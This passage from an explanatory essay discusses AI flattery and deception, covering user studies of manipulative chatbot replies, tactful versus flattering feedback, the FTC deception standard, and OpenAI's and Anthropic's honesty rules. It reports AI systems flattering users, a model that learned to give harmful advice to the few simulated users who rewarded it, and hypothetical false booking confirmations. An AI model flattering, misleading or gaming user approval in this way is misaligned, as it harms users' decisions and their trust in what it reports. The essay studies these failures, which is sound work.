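Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 people, all aged 18 to 29, who compared manipulative chatbot replies with neutral ones in eleven scenarios. Most resisted replies they saw as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or preferred some of them because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. Many also overlooked flattery or took it for normal politeness, so some didn't object because they hadn't noticed the manipulation.

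The defence is weaker when the user asks for a judgement. Some people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called an endorsing model fair or objective. They presumably wouldn't have minded learning that the reply was kind, but they might well have minded learning that the same chatbot would have endorsed the other person's conduct if that person had asked first. They treated the endorsement as evidence about who was right, which it isn't if anyone can get it.

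A reviewer can be tactful without deceiving anyone. Suppose a student's essay assumes in its third section what it is supposed to prove. A blunt reviewer writes, "The argument fails because section three assumes the conclusion." A tactful one writes, "Your opening is clear. Section three assumes the conclusion, so the argument doesn't work yet, but you can fix that." A flatterer writes, "Lovely essay! You might tighten section three." The student learns from either of the first two reviews that her argument fails, but after the third she may hand in the essay without fixing it.

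A practical check for tactful wording is therefore to ask the reader afterwards what was wrong and how serious it was. If the answers match the reviewer's real opinion, only the tone has changed. The check also catches flattery made entirely of true statements, such as a review that praises the opening and never mentions section three. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments responded far more to a reply's judgement than to its tone, so warmth and honesty are at least separable in practice.

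*Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* summarises an example from Anthropic's guidance for Claude. A person whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude needn't recite every missed symptom, but it shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done. It can point out that hindsight gives a clarity they didn't have at the time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared. Both statements can be true. But if the person then asked directly whether earlier treatment would have helped, giving only the comforting part of the answer would start to mislead them.

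### Legal and developers' standards

Under a 1983 policy statement from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. "Material" means likely to affect what people choose or do about a product. The FTC doesn't need to show that a company meant to mislead anyone, so it doesn't have to settle disputes about an AI model's intentions.

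This standard closely matches the questions about false beliefs and decisions, but gives much less weight to the designer's good intentions. A company can't excuse a material deception by saying that customers enjoyed it. The standard doesn't cover trivial cases, because they influence nobody's choices. Artificial static on an internet call, for example, is unlikely to persuade anyone to buy a subscription. The judgment on TurboTax's animation would depend largely on whether it influenced customers' decision to pay, which Waddell suspected but didn't test.

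When a company aims a practice at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Personalised AI complicates this. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, a model learned to give harmful advice mainly to the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it, though nobody had aimed the advice at them. An average user would have seen nothing wrong, so a regulator who tested the chatbot as one could miss the problem.

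In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the change as a way to help models use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency mean being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Being truthful about what it does rules out the false booking confirmation. Another of the values is to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This counts against flattery that leaves someone less able to judge her own position, even if nothing in it is false.

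The harder cases still need interpretation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He complained that in many of the new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model or a reader what to do when considerations conflict. An example about a false confirmation would be easy in this way. An example about advising a grieving user who wants comfort but also has a decision to make would teach more.

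Anthropic's standard is stricter about kind untruths than Adar's. Anthropic wants Claude to be extremely helpful while remaining honest and caring, and *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) rules out white lies, as well as false impressions deliberately created with true statements or selective framing. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes the company's reason, which is that as AI systems become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what the systems tell them about the world and about the systems themselves. A model's policy of telling white lies would also affect far more people than a white lie between friends, because it would apply to everyone who asks the model for an opinion.

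Anthropic also treats deliberate vagueness as a failure of honesty if its purpose is to placate someone or avoid controversy, and wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". Keeping something private is different because it needn't give anyone a false belief. If a business that uses Claude asks it not to reveal its system prompt, Claude may decline to share the prompt but shouldn't deny having one. The user then knows there is something she hasn't seen.

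Under either company's standard, the therapy robot that reported 9 degrees would have to encourage its patient honestly. Some patients might recover more slowly as a result, but patients could believe the robot's other readings.

Neither standard deals as well with the interface around a model. If the software holds back a model's answer for nine seconds, the answer itself can still be honest. The FTC's standard covers practices as well as statements, so it could apply if the pause helped sell a subscription that promised deeper thinking.
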